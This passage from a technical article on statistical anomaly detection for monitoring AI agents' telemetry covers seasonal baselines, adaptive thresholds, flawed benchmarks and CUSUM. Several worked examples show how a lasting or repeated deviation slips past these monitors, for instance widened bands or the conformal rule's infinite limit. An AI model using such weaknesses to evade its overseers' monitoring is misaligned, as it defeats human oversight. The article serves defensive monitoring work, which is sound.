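| 4 (one slot, four weeks) | 3.7% | 6 |
| 10 (the same hour on all weekdays, two weeks) | 0.9% | 1.6 |
| 20 (the same hour on all weekdays, four weeks) | 0.4% | 0.7 |
| Very many | 0.14% | 0.2 |

An operator who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution could set the limit at the highest count so far. If the weeks are alike and there are four past values, the next value is equally likely to hold any rank among the five, so it exceeds the limit one time in five. The operator would have to wait about 100 weeks on average to see a count above a slot's 99th percentile.

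Most methods therefore pool slots, treating several hours as if they were one. Splunk's *Create adaptive KPI thresholds in ITSI* describes a product that sorts the last seven days of data into time blocks that the operator chooses and computes a threshold for each. Pooling the five weekdays, as in the table, greatly reduces false alarms, but if Mondays are much busier than Fridays, the shared limit will be too tight for Mondays and too loose for Fridays. Brutlag's software instead averages each seasonal coefficient with its neighbours, over a window of 5% of the cycle. That window is a little over an hour for a daily cycle but more than eight hours for a weekly one, which is long enough to blur the difference between night and morning.

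Measuring more often does little to show how much traffic varies from week to week. At one value per minute, two weeks give 120 values for the 3 a.m. hour on Tuesdays, but they come from only two nights. They show how much traffic varies from minute to minute within that hour.

The learning period also depends on the method's weights. With a weekly season, the last four weeks make up 76% of a seasonal coefficient when γ is 0.3, but only 34% when γ is 0.1. At the lower γ, the starting value still makes up 39% of the coefficient after ten weeks. Brutlag's software uses the first cycle to set the seasonal coefficients and the second to set the deviations, so it takes two weeks to produce a complete band for a weekly season.

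The vendors let operators start earlier. In a blog post, AWS recommends at least three days of data for CloudWatch. If those days are Monday to Wednesday, the model has no weekend data, and the first quiet Saturday may look like a failure.

Dynatrace advises running a new detector for two to four weeks, recording its alarms without notifying anyone. It also suggests that a healthy service should be in an alarm state no more than 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. A trial of that length can expose a badly chosen limit but cannot confirm such a low rate for one agent. If none of the 672 hourly checks in four weeks raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

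### How one incident widens the band

Brutlag's equations update the baseline after every observation, including abnormal ones. Suppose the 400 extra calls at 3 a.m. trigger no alarm, perhaps because the alarm rule requires several abnormal hours in a row. With a γ of 0.3, the excess raises the forecast for the same hour next week by about 0.3 × 400 = 120 calls.

In full, with an α of 0.02 and no trend, the level rises from 400 to 408. The seasonal coefficient changes from −224 to

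0.3 × (576 − 408) + 0.7 × (−224) ≈ −106

By the following Tuesday the level has returned to about 400, so the forecast is 294 instead of 176. The same incident also changes the deviation, from 20 to

0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 20 = 134

The upper limit is therefore 294 + 3 × 134 = 696. An intruder who repeats the incident exactly a week later, with 576 calls in total, stays well inside the band. If the Tuesdays in between are normal instead, the band recovers slowly:

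| Tuesday at 3 a.m. | Forecast | Upper limit | Result of 576 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 176 | 236 | outside the band |
| 1 week later | 294 | 696 | inside |
| 2 weeks later | 258 | 646 | inside |
| 3 weeks later | 234 | 579 | inside |
| 4 weeks later | 216 | 510 | outside |

The wider deviation weakens detection more than the higher forecast does. If the deviation had stayed at 20, the limit one week later would have been 354, and the repeated incident would still have fallen outside the band.

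Seasonal baselines can absorb real outages in a similar way. *オフラインへの移行*, a Japanese-language post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare about detecting outages from traffic, discusses a series of government-ordered shutdowns on one network. Each shutdown is easy to recognise, but an algorithm that uses only weekly patterns eventually treats such shutdowns as expected traffic. Behaviour that changes a little every week is absorbed more slowly and needs different remedies.

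A single incident distorts a median less than a mean. If the last four Tuesdays had 150, 190, 168 and 576 calls, the mean is 271 but the median is 179. With only two weeks of data, the median equals the mean, so this advantage disappears. If the two Tuesdays had 176 and 576 calls, the counts alone don't show which one was normal.

### Excluding known incidents

The direct remedy is to keep the incident out of the baseline. In the Holt-Winters method, the software treats the affected hour as missing, uses the forecast in place of the observed count, and leaves the seasonal coefficient at −224 and the deviation at 20. Next Tuesday's upper limit therefore stays at 236.

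AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it "critical" to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data. AWS's *PutAnomalyDetector* allows at most ten excluded periods per model. A team that deploys a new version of its agent every working day and excludes each deployment would use all ten in a two-week training period.

Exclusion also removes data that are already scarce, since excluding one of two Tuesdays leaves only one. The operator can exclude only incidents they know about, so an excess that nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed three weeks later, has already changed the limits.

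Even when an operator knows about an event and wants to exclude it from the baseline, they have to decide where it ended. On 31 May 2000, traffic on a link between two WebTV data centres fell to zero during scheduled maintenance in the early morning, jumped afterwards and rose again in the afternoon. Both increases went outside Brutlag's band for about two hours. He thought the maintenance might explain the whole day's traffic, which would make the alarms false positives, but he was not sure. Excluding only the maintenance period would have left both increases in the baseline.

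CloudWatch can exclude some outliers automatically. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* lists three filtering strengths and warns that stronger filtering may also suppress legitimate spikes. It also lists three adaptation speeds. A fast model follows a changed workload sooner but is more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. AWS's *Operationalizing CloudWatch Anomaly Detection* says that after a sudden jump, for example from 1 to 1,000, the band usually takes several hours to adapt. If a team responds slowly, the alarm may therefore stop while the agent is still misbehaving.

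Operators can also correct CloudWatch by marking an alarm as false or reporting a missed anomaly. They can give reasons such as "Bands learning too fast" or "Bands learning too slow", and CloudWatch adjusts the learning rate or the band width accordingly. This works only if the operator has judged the incident correctly, because dismissing a real attack as a false alarm makes the next attack harder to detect.

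### Month-ends, public holidays and clock changes

A weekly profile cannot predict events that follow the calendar month. An agent that prepares invoices may do five times its usual work on the last working day of the month. The previous month-end is usually 28 to 33 days back, which is outside CloudWatch's training period and usually outside a four-week window. According to the AWS blog post, CloudWatch also can't model one-time events such as Black Friday. The operator can use older records to set a separate limit for these days, but a year of records contains only twelve month-ends.

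A public holiday can cause a false alarm on the day and a missed anomaly a week later. If the example agent's users take a Monday off, its traffic at 10 a.m. is 176 calls instead of the usual 1,000, and the band raises an alarm as if the agent had failed. With a γ of 0.3, the forecast for the same hour on the following Monday drops to roughly 750, and the upper limit rises from 1,300 to about 1,700. If traffic is back to normal that Monday, an extra 400 calls would go undetected.

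On the holiday itself, 400 unwanted calls would bring the total to 576, still below the band. An operator with alarms only for high values would get no alert, and one with alarms for low values would get an alert but probably attribute it to the holiday. Cloudflare found a similar problem in traffic from Madagascar, where a weekend, a public holiday and an outage all had similar volumes. On the day of the outage, traffic began to rise as on a working day and then dropped suddenly. Cloudflare concludes that the software must be given information about holidays in advance.

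Clock changes shift people's working hours relative to telemetry recorded in a fixed time zone. When the clocks go forward, the example agent's users start work an hour earlier in the telemetry, but the forecast still follows their old hours. Their first working hour has 1,000 calls against a forecast of 176, and the hour after they finish has 176 against a forecast of 1,000. The forecast is therefore wrong for two hours a day, or ten hours in the first working week. *Daylight saving time calendars*, from the monitoring company Elastic, says that clock changes can cause a burst of false positives because the models need a few days to adapt.

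CloudWatch lets operators set a time zone for each metric so that the model adjusts automatically for daylight saving time. This suits an agent whose work follows people in one country. If an agent has customers in several time zones or runs jobs on a UTC schedule, the adjustment can introduce the error it was meant to remove. Separate baselines for user-triggered and automatic tasks also help with this problem.

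### Agents with no history

A new agent has no history from which to build a seasonal baseline. New Relic recommends a fixed limit for new metrics until one to four weeks of data are available. The same problem can arise when an operator monitors many agents with one query. New Relic can split such a query into up to 20,000 series, each with its own baseline, but it builds these baselines from scratch even if it already holds data for the series.

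The operator can also borrow a baseline from similar, older agents, using their weekly pattern and scaling it to the new agent's call volume in its first days. For example, an established agent like the one above makes 11,640 calls on a normal weekday, 1,000 an hour for nine hours and 176 an hour for the other fifteen. If the new agent makes 2,910 calls on its first weekday, a quarter as many, its forecast for 3 a.m. is 176 ÷ 4 = 44 calls.

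The spread should shrink proportionally less than the forecast. If calls arrive independently, cutting traffic to a quarter halves the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 20 becomes 10 rather than 5. Real calls come in bursts, which is a reason to start with an even wider band.

As the new agent builds up its own record, the operator can phase out the borrowed forecast. One simple formula counts it as a fixed number of weeks, k, alongside n weeks of the agent's own data:

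forecast = (n × own average + k × borrowed forecast) ÷ (n + k)

With k = 2, one observed Tuesday of 80 calls raises the forecast from 44 to (80 + 88) ÷ 3 = 56. After eight weeks, the agent's own data have 80% of the weight in the forecast.

A new agent's borrowed baseline must come from older agents that do the same kind of work. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that normal behaviour differs greatly between an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents and one that writes code, so generic thresholds produce false alarms or missed detections. It suggests tracking outgoing e-mails for a customer-support agent and executed commands for a coding agent. Even among agents of the same type, one may serve office workers and another run all night, and their average daily pattern would fit neither. A borrowed baseline also passes on any fault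 that the older agents share.

Some agents run for a single task and end within minutes, so they never build up a weekly record. Their operator can set the baseline for something that lasts, such as the type of job. For ordinary software, Dynatrace similarly recommends alerting on the total across versions or short-lived instances, because splitting the data produces many redundant alarms. In security monitoring, however, a total can hide one agent's unusual behaviour. If a hundred agents each make 176 calls at 3 a.m., an extra 400 calls from one of them raises the total of 17,600 by only 2.3%.

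The operator can keep the total for detecting general faults and also compare each short-lived agent with earlier runs of the same job. If the job normally takes ten to fifteen tool calls, a run that makes 400 is unusual at any hour. This comparison doesn't depend on a weekly cycle, and a few hundred earlier runs may accumulate in a day. The operator needs a new reference when the job changes.

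## Thresholds that adjust themselves, from spacecraft telemetry onwards

A seasonal baseline gives the operator a residual for every hour, but the operator still needs a limit above which a residual triggers an alarm. In the seasonal bands above, a person sets that limit by choosing a multiplier, such as three deviations. The right multiplier varies a lot between series (New Relic's example needed more than 10), and an operator with hundreds of series can't tune each one by eye. Three published rules calculate the limit from the data instead. The first comes from NASA, which also released the spacecraft data that many later detectors were tested on.

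### NASA's dynamic threshold

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for two spacecraft, the soil-moisture satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity. For each telemetry channel, the engineers trained a small LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps of a sequence. The network predicts the channel's next value from its last 250 values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. The absolute prediction error serves as the residual. The software smooths these errors because even normal abrupt changes often cause brief spikes.

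The rule then considers several candidate thresholds of the form

ε = μ + z · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors over the last 2,100 minutes, and z runs from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. For each candidate, the software removes all errors above it and calculates how far the mean and the standard deviation fall. It chooses the candidate with the highest score:

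score = (Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) ÷ (errors above ε + (separate runs above ε)²)

The score is high when a few errors, close together in time, account for much of the average and the spread. Squaring the number of runs lowers the score when the flagged errors are scattered.

Suppose that, over the last hundred hours, an agent's hourly error was 2 calls in each of 48 hours, 4 calls in each of 47 hours, 14 calls in one isolated hour, and 20 calls in each of four consecutive hours. The mean error is 3.78 calls and the standard deviation is 3.62.

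| z | Threshold | Errors above it | Separate runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12.8 | 5 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 4 | 14.6 to 18.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 4.5 or more | 20.1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software therefore flags the four-hour run and ignores the isolated error of 14.

Because the rule searches for the best threshold, it can flag the peaks of ordinary noise. A second step, called pruning, removes many of these false alarms. The software lists the peak of each flagged run in descending order, adds the largest unflagged error at the end, and calculates the percentage drop from each value to the next. Runs above the last drop that exceeds a set minimum stay flagged, and the software reclassifies the rest as normal. In Hundman and colleagues' example, the peaks are 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest unflagged error is 0.00994. The drops are 23% and 7%, so with a minimum of 10%,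 only the first run remains an anomaly. In the agent example, the drop from 20 to 14 is 30%, so the run stays flagged.

### What the NASA experiment found

Hundman and colleagues collected 105 anomalies in 82 channels from the two missions' incident reports. They classed 62 as point anomalies and 43 as contextual, counting collective anomalies as contextual. For each channel, they trained the network on two days of data and evaluated it on about the next five days, which included the anomaly.

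Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm. The team applied its own rule and a rival one to the same prediction errors. The rival rule assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold with pruning | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Dynamic threshold without pruning | 48.9% | 84.8% |
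| Normal distribution, strict setting | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Normal distribution, loose setting | 75.8% | 71.4% |

These percentages imply that pruning cut the false alarms from about 93 to 12, while the number of anomalies found fell from 89 to 84. (The paper gives a combined F0.5 score of 0.71 for the best result, but a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 80.0% would give about 0.86.) The normal-distribution rule probably did worse because it wrongly assumed that the smoothed errors were normally distributed. A statistical test rejected normality for every set of them.

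The experiment shows how much the threshold rule matters. Hundman and colleagues did not compare the neural network with simpler ways of predicting the next value, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network was necessary.

The team also called its precision figures "overly optimistic", because each test stretch contained at least one anomaly, whereas most channels on a working spacecraft have none. The test covered 496,444 one-minute values, or about 345 days of data from one channel, so 12 false alarms amount to one per channel every 29 days. At that rate, the 700 or so channels in the live SMAP pilot would produce about 24 false alarms a day. The team named false positives as a major obstacle to wider use and reported that even a couple of wasted investigations could put engineers off.

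To reduce false alarms further, the pilot system used earlier alarms and the engineers' verdicts on them to set a minimum severity for channels that raised alarms too often. Monitoring an AI agent this way carries the same risk as the feedback buttons in CloudWatch, because a reviewer may wrongly dismiss an attack.

Recall was 85.5% for the SMAP satellite, whose work is routine, but 69.4% for the Curiosity rover, whose activities were more varied and sometimes absent from the training data. In this respect, an agent that processes invoices is more like SMAP, and one that handles any user request is more like Curiosity.

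The threshold also stops flagging a deviation that lasts long enough. Suppose the errors jump from one steady level to a higher one and stay there. When the high errors make up a share f of the 2,100 minutes, they lie √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean, however large the jump. This distance falls to 2.5, the smallest multiplier the rule considers, when f reaches 13.8%, after about 290 minutes. From then on, every candidate threshold is at or above the high errors. The first alarms would have come much earlier, but someone who opened the dashboard in the sixth hour might find no current anomaly.

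### A limit based on the largest residuals

The second rule comes from extreme value theory. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) explain in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* that statisticians developed this theory after the North Sea flood of 1953, when they had to work out how high Dutch dikes should be to withstand waves higher than any on record. An operator who wants one false alarm in 10,000 checks but has only 1,000 past residuals has a similar problem.

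The theory makes this possible because the tails of most distributions have similar shapes. The amounts by which observations exceed a high value *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. This distribution has a scale *s* and a shape *ξ*. A positive shape means a heavy tail, a shape of zero means a tail that falls off exponentially, and a negative shape means there is a largest possible value.

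If N of n observations exceed *u*, the limit L that a new observation exceeds with probability q is approximately

L = u + (s/ξ) · [(q · n/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 hourly residuals are above 10 calls, and the fitted scale is 4. The operator wants q to be one in 10,000, or about one false alarm every 14 months. Then q · n/N is 0.005, and a shape of 0.2 gives

L = 10 + (4/0.2) · (0.005^(−0.2) − 1) ≈ 48

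The limit depends heavily on the shape. With the same scale, a shape of zero gives a limit of 31, and a shape of 0.5 gives 115. Twenty exceedances are too few to tell these shapes apart reliably, since the standard error of the shape estimate is about 0.27. A lower *u* would give more exceedances, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) notes that it also biases the fit by including values that don't belong to the tail.

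This rule suits the heavy-tailed sessions on the Ant platform better than "mean plus three standard deviations", because it estimates how common very large sessions are. It may still produce a limit too high to be useful, because if huge sessions are normal for an agent, a limit that rarely raises false alarms has to allow them.

Siffer and colleagues' streaming version, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 values and then handles each new value in one of three ways. If the value is above L, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the value out of all later calculations. If it is between *u* and L, SPOT adds it to the exceedances and refits the tail. If it is below *u*, SPOT only increases n.

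Leaving out flagged values prevents an incident from widening the limit, as one did in the Holt-Winters example. But it also prevents the limit from adapting to legitimate change. If a new tool permanently raises an agent's hourly calls from 100 to 160, and 160 is above the limit, SPOT will raise an alarm every hour until somebody intervenes. Values just below L can still raise the limit gradually.

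SPOT assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. DSPOT, Siffer and colleagues' version for drifting data, subtracts a moving average of recent values, then applies the same rule to the differences. If the average includes flagged values, it catches up with the rise to 160 calls and the alarms stop, whether the cause was a new tool or an intruder. If it leaves them out, the alarms continue in both cases.

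### The conformal rule and its guarantee

The third rule sets how often alarms occur. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking argument as the example of the four past Tuesdays in the previous section. With 1,000 past residuals, a limit at the 990th smallest raises an alarm in 11 of 1,001 cases, or about 1.1% of the time. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the new residual to be interchangeable with the old ones, and drift breaks this condition.

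Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with drift by changing the percentile after every observation:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g · [a − err(t)]

The target *a* is the alarm rate the operator wants. The working level a(t) sets the current limit at the 100 · (1 − a(t)) percentile of past residuals. The error err(t) is 1 if the observation falls outside the limit and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the step size. Each alarm lowers the working level, which widens the limit, and each check without an alarm narrows the limit slightly. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments.

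With a target of 1%, a quiet hour raises the working level by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, and an alarm lowers it by 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495. Suppose an intruder takes over an agent in hour 2 and stays, and every residual from then on is larger than any in a fixed set of 1,000 past residuals.

| Hour | Working level | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01000 | 99th percentile | no alarm |
| 2 | 0.01005 | just below the 99th percentile | alarm |
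| 3 | 0.00510 | about the 99.5th percentile | alarm |
| 4 | 0.00015 | largest past residual | alarm |
| 5 | −0.00480 | infinite | no alarm possible |

When the working level is below zero, the rule sets an infinite limit. It takes 96 quiet hours to bring the level back to zero, so no behaviour can raise an alarm for four days. In hour 101 the limit is again the largest past residual, and the intruder triggers an alarm. That alarm pushes the level down to −0.00495, and the next one comes in hour 201. The intruder therefore causes one alarm every 100 hours, which matches the operator's 1% target.

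A smaller step size delays this. With *g* at 0.0005, the intruder sets off 21 alarms in a row before the limit becomes infinite. But each alarm still takes 99 quiet hours to offset, so the long-run rate is the same.

Gibbs and Candès prove that this happens with any data. After T observations, the difference between the actual alarm rate and the target is at most

(max{a(1), 1 − a(1)} + g) ÷ (T · g)

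In the example, a year of hourly checks gives a bound of 0.995 ÷ (8,760 × 0.005), or about 2.3 percentage points, which is loose for a target of 1%. With one check a minute, the bound after a year is about 0.04 points. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. The alarm rate in any particular hour or week may differ from 1%.

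Gibbs and Candès wanted forecast ranges that keep their intended error rate when conditions change, and the guarantee is valuable for that purpose. They tested the rule on stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ranges without the adjustment missed the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to it. A monitoring team would want the opposite result, because alarms should increase during a crisis.

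The guarantee therefore makes the alarm rate useless as a sign of health. An agent that worked normally all year and one that an intruder controlled for most of it can both trigger alarms on about 1% of the year's checks. The operator can instead watch the working level. If it stays near or below zero for days, the rule has widened the limit unusually far. The operator can also set a fixed maximum for the limit, but the guarantee no longer holds once that maximum constrains the limit.

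### Asking a language model what to learn

In *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) survey agents that analyse time series. They describe the risk that a continually updated detector may learn to treat brief anomalies as normal. In one system they discuss, a language model decides which changes the detector should learn.

*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) uses a forecasting model to predict a range for each value, including estimates of the lower quartile Q1 and upper quartile Q3. The software flags a value if it lies below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), which would be about 0.7% of values if the data followed a normal distribution. A language model then classifies the change as passing noise or a sustained shift, based on the data before and after the flagged value. Only sustained shifts are added to the data for retraining the forecasting model.

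This protects the baseline from brief faults but not from a lasting compromise. If an intruder doubled an agent's traffic and kept it there, the language model would correctly classify the change as a sustained shift, and the forecaster would then learn it. The language model, like a human investigator, would need evidence from outside the series to tell whether an intruder or a new tool had caused the shift.

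Devireddy and Huang report that retraining the forecaster improved detection on most of the datasets they used, compared with leaving it unchanged. They measured detection with ROC AUC, a score that can be misleading when anomalies are rare.

### Flaws in the test data

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular test datasets, including NASA's, and argued that much of the field's apparent progress might be illusory. Their argument matters to operators who use published test results to choose between detectors.

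Wu and Keogh first object that many of the problems are trivial. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly changes the values by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying series becomes constant, which a program can detect by checking for three equal values in a row. They estimate that perhaps 10% of the NASA examples are even mildly challenging. In a collection from Yahoo, they solved 316 of 367 series with a single line of code. For 193 of these, it was enough to check whether the change from one value to the next exceeded a fixed number.

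Wu and Keogh tuned their one-line detectors separately for each series, knowing the correct answers, so the same code would probably do worse on live data. Their result is still strong evidence that the Yahoo series can't be used to judge whether a complicated detector is worth its complexity.

They also found that anomalies make up an unrealistic share of some series. In three NASA series, a single anomalous stretch covers more than half of the test data, and in another dozen or so it covers at least a third. Some labels also look wrong. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical drops, but only one is labelled as an anomaly, so a detector that finds both is penalised. The fourth flaw is run-to-failure bias. Many recordings end when the system fails, so a detector can do well by guessing that the anomaly is near the end.

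Wu and Keogh's alternative, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series. A detector only has to locate that anomaly, which makes the score easy to interpret. The archive doesn't test whether a detector raises no alarm when nothing is wrong, as is the case in most of an agent operator's checks.

### Point adjustment

The usual way of scoring results created a further problem, because it can inflate a detector's score. Under a procedure called point adjustment, a detector that flags any single point in an anomalous stretch gets credit for every point in it. The rationale is that one alarm during an incident may be enough for an operator to respond. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* gives an example in which point adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1, a common measure equal to twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum,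 from 0.32 to 0.85, although the predictions are the same.

Long anomalies make this easy to exploit. Suppose 5% of the minutes in a dataset are anomalous, in stretches of 200 minutes, and a program flags 2% of all minutes at random. It hits a given stretch at least once with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

| Score of the random program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each minute counted separately | 5% | 2% | 0.03 |
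| With point adjustment | 72% | 98% | 0.83 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random scores can match the best published methods under point adjustment. Even without point adjustment, an untrained neural network performed about as well as existing methods.

Point adjustment also ignores detection delay, because an alarm in the last minute of an incident earns as much credit as one in the first. Hundman and colleagues' scoring ignored delay too, since they counted an anomaly as found if any part of a flagged run overlapped it. But they counted each anomaly once instead of crediting every minute in it, so random flags would have produced many false positives and a low precision.

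Researchers have since proposed many replacement scores. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes some that reward a detector for covering more of the anomalous stretch. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested replacement scores using detectors with no skill, on the 250 series of the UCR archive and five other collections. Lyu measured how often a skill-free detector could reach 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

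In a single random attempt this happened on at most 11% of the UCR series, so the replacements were a clear improvement. When Lyu kept only the best of 41 attempts, as a researcher might by rerunning a program with different random starting values, the share rose to 98% for affiliation F1, a popular score. It was 60% for VUS-ROC and 8% for the closely related VUS-PR.

ROC AUC and related metrics measure how often an anomalous point gets a higher score than a normal one. A detector that scores points at random averages about 0.5 on these metrics, but its results vary widely when a series has only one anomalous stretch, and the best of 41 runs can look excellent by chance. On precision-recall metrics such as VUS-PR, a random detector stays close to zero when anomalies are rare, because few of its flags are correct. In a typical series from the UCR archive, 0.34% of points are anomalous. An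 operator comparing products should therefore ask for precision-recall scores and how many runs were done to get them.

### Newer benchmarks, and simple against deep methods

*The Elephant in the Room* (2024) introduced the benchmark TSB-AD, with 1,070 curated series from 40 datasets, to deal with these problems. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), TSB-AD has separate lists of series for tuning detectors and for reporting results, so that researchers can't tune a detector on the series used to score it. Lyu notes that the benchmark's recommended main score is VUS-PR.

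TSB-AD is still much easier than live monitoring in some ways. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that 4.5% of points are anomalous in the benchmark's 350 single-variable test series and 5.0% in its 180 multi-variable ones. When 5% of points are anomalous, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of normal points has a precision of 81%. If one point in a thousand is anomalous, its precision falls to about 7%.

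Some studies also use information that a live monitor would not have. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), a self-described study of offline detection that uses TSB-AD, rescales each series with the mean and spread of the entire series, including the part after the anomaly. A monitor that has to judge an agent's traffic as it arrives can't rescale this way, because it doesn't yet have the later data.

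These studies don't settle whether an operator needs deep learning. Wu and Keogh's one-line programs and Kim and colleagues' untrained network both suggest that many published gains came from easy data or lenient scoring, but neither result shows that simple methods would outperform deep learning on harder data. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos observe in *TSB-AutoAD* that a detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, presented in 2026, analyses 37 metrics and concludes that it is still unclear which methods are best, largely because evaluation has been flawed.

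Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, tested open-source, general-purpose language models on spacecraft telemetry with simulated faults, in which a sensor froze, shifted by a fixed amount or drifted. The models did well on single series but trailed specialised detectors. On several series at once, the accuracy of the models' alarms was close to that of random guessing. The models did better when they predicted the next values and the software flagged large errors than when they looked for anomalies directly.

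That study's scores are closer to what an operator needs than F1 is. They measure whether an alarm is correct, how quickly it arrives and whether it continues through the fault. The third measure would show the weakness of the conformal rule, which raises three alarms at the start of a lasting deviation and then almost none.

Since no method is clearly best, an operator has good reason to start with a simple baseline and threshold, which are also easier to explain to whoever investigates an alarm. A neural network should replace them only if it performs better on the operator's own data.

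### The missing link to agent telemetry

The papers that introduced the three rules did not test them on AI agents. Hundman and colleagues used spacecraft data, Siffer and colleagues reported results on network attacks and stock prices, and Gibbs and Candès's volatility test also used stock prices. *No Scale Left Behind* lists server metrics, industrial control systems, medical signals, finance and human activity among TSB-AD's sources. Server metrics are probably the closest to agent telemetry, although an agent, unlike a server, chooses its own next action.

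The precision and recall figures above therefore can't predict how the rules would perform on an agent. An operator can get more relevant figures by replaying a few weeks of the agent's telemetry with artificial deviations added, such as 400 extra calls in one hour or 60 extra calls every hour for two weeks. The one-hour burst tests whether the threshold is tight enough. The two-week step shows how long the alarms continue before the threshold adjusts to the change. The unaltered weeks give an estimate of the false-alarm rate. The replay should calculate each threshold only from data that would have been available at the time.

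## Monitors that follow an agent step by step

Hourly totals can miss a failure inside a single run. A coding agent might repeat a failing command forty times and give up within a few minutes, while the hour's total stays close to normal. Some monitors therefore treat each step as an observation and try to raise an alarm before the run ends. Two studies from 2026 show what such monitors can detect and how they can be misconfigured. Both use CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over the baseline.

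### A CUSUM worked by hand

The usual formula for detecting increases is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the residual in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted at each observation so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The sum S never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later fault. The software raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

The agent in the first worked example made about 100 tool calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which in calls means an allowance of 1.4 and a limit of 14. Over the ten normal hours, the sum peaks at 4.2. Suppose a minor fault then adds three calls to every hour, and the random variation happens to repeat that of the first ten hours:

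| Hour | Residual | Residual minus 1.4 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 13 | 3 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 0 | −1.4 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 8 | 6.6 | 15.0, alarm |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the sixth hour of the fault. A limit of three standard deviations, or 8.4 calls, would not have raised one, because the largest residual is 8.

Statisticians compare such rules by their average run length, the average number of observations up to and including the first alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives these values for rules that watch for both increases and decreases:

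| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

With one check an hour, the three-sigma rule takes almost two days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The CUSUM takes about ten hours and raises fewer false alarms. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the three-sigma rule is slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

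The allowance k should be half the shift the operator wants to detect. If the mean of a normally distributed residual rises from 0 to δ, the logarithm of how much likelier a value z has become is δ · (z − δ/2). A value is therefore evidence for the shift if it is above δ/2 and against it if below. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a university lecture, notes that this choice detects a shift of size δ sooner than any other rule with the same average run length before a false alarm. With k = 0.5, the CUSUM is tuned to shifts of one standard deviation. A shift of half a standard deviation adds nothing to the sum on average, so only random variation carries the sum over the limit, which explains the 38 observations in the table.

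These run lengths assume independent, normally distributed observations with a known mean and spread. An agent's steps are rarely independent, since one failed call often leads to another. A limit of 5 may therefore raise far more false alarms than the table suggests, and setting the limit from the agent's own normal runs is safer.

### From one step's telemetry to an alarm

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, did this with 2,823 agent runs. The agents used three small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two versions of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the failures were created by a program that injected a fault at a known step, so detection delay could be measured. How realistic the runs were is less clear, because Dubey describes 770 of them as live agents with real tools in one passage, describes all of them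 that way in another, and lists mock tools among the study's limitations.

The basic monitor turns each step into 43 numbers. Thirty-two summarise the step's text, using a fixed calculation on three-character sequences, and four describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The other seven describe the action, including its type, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

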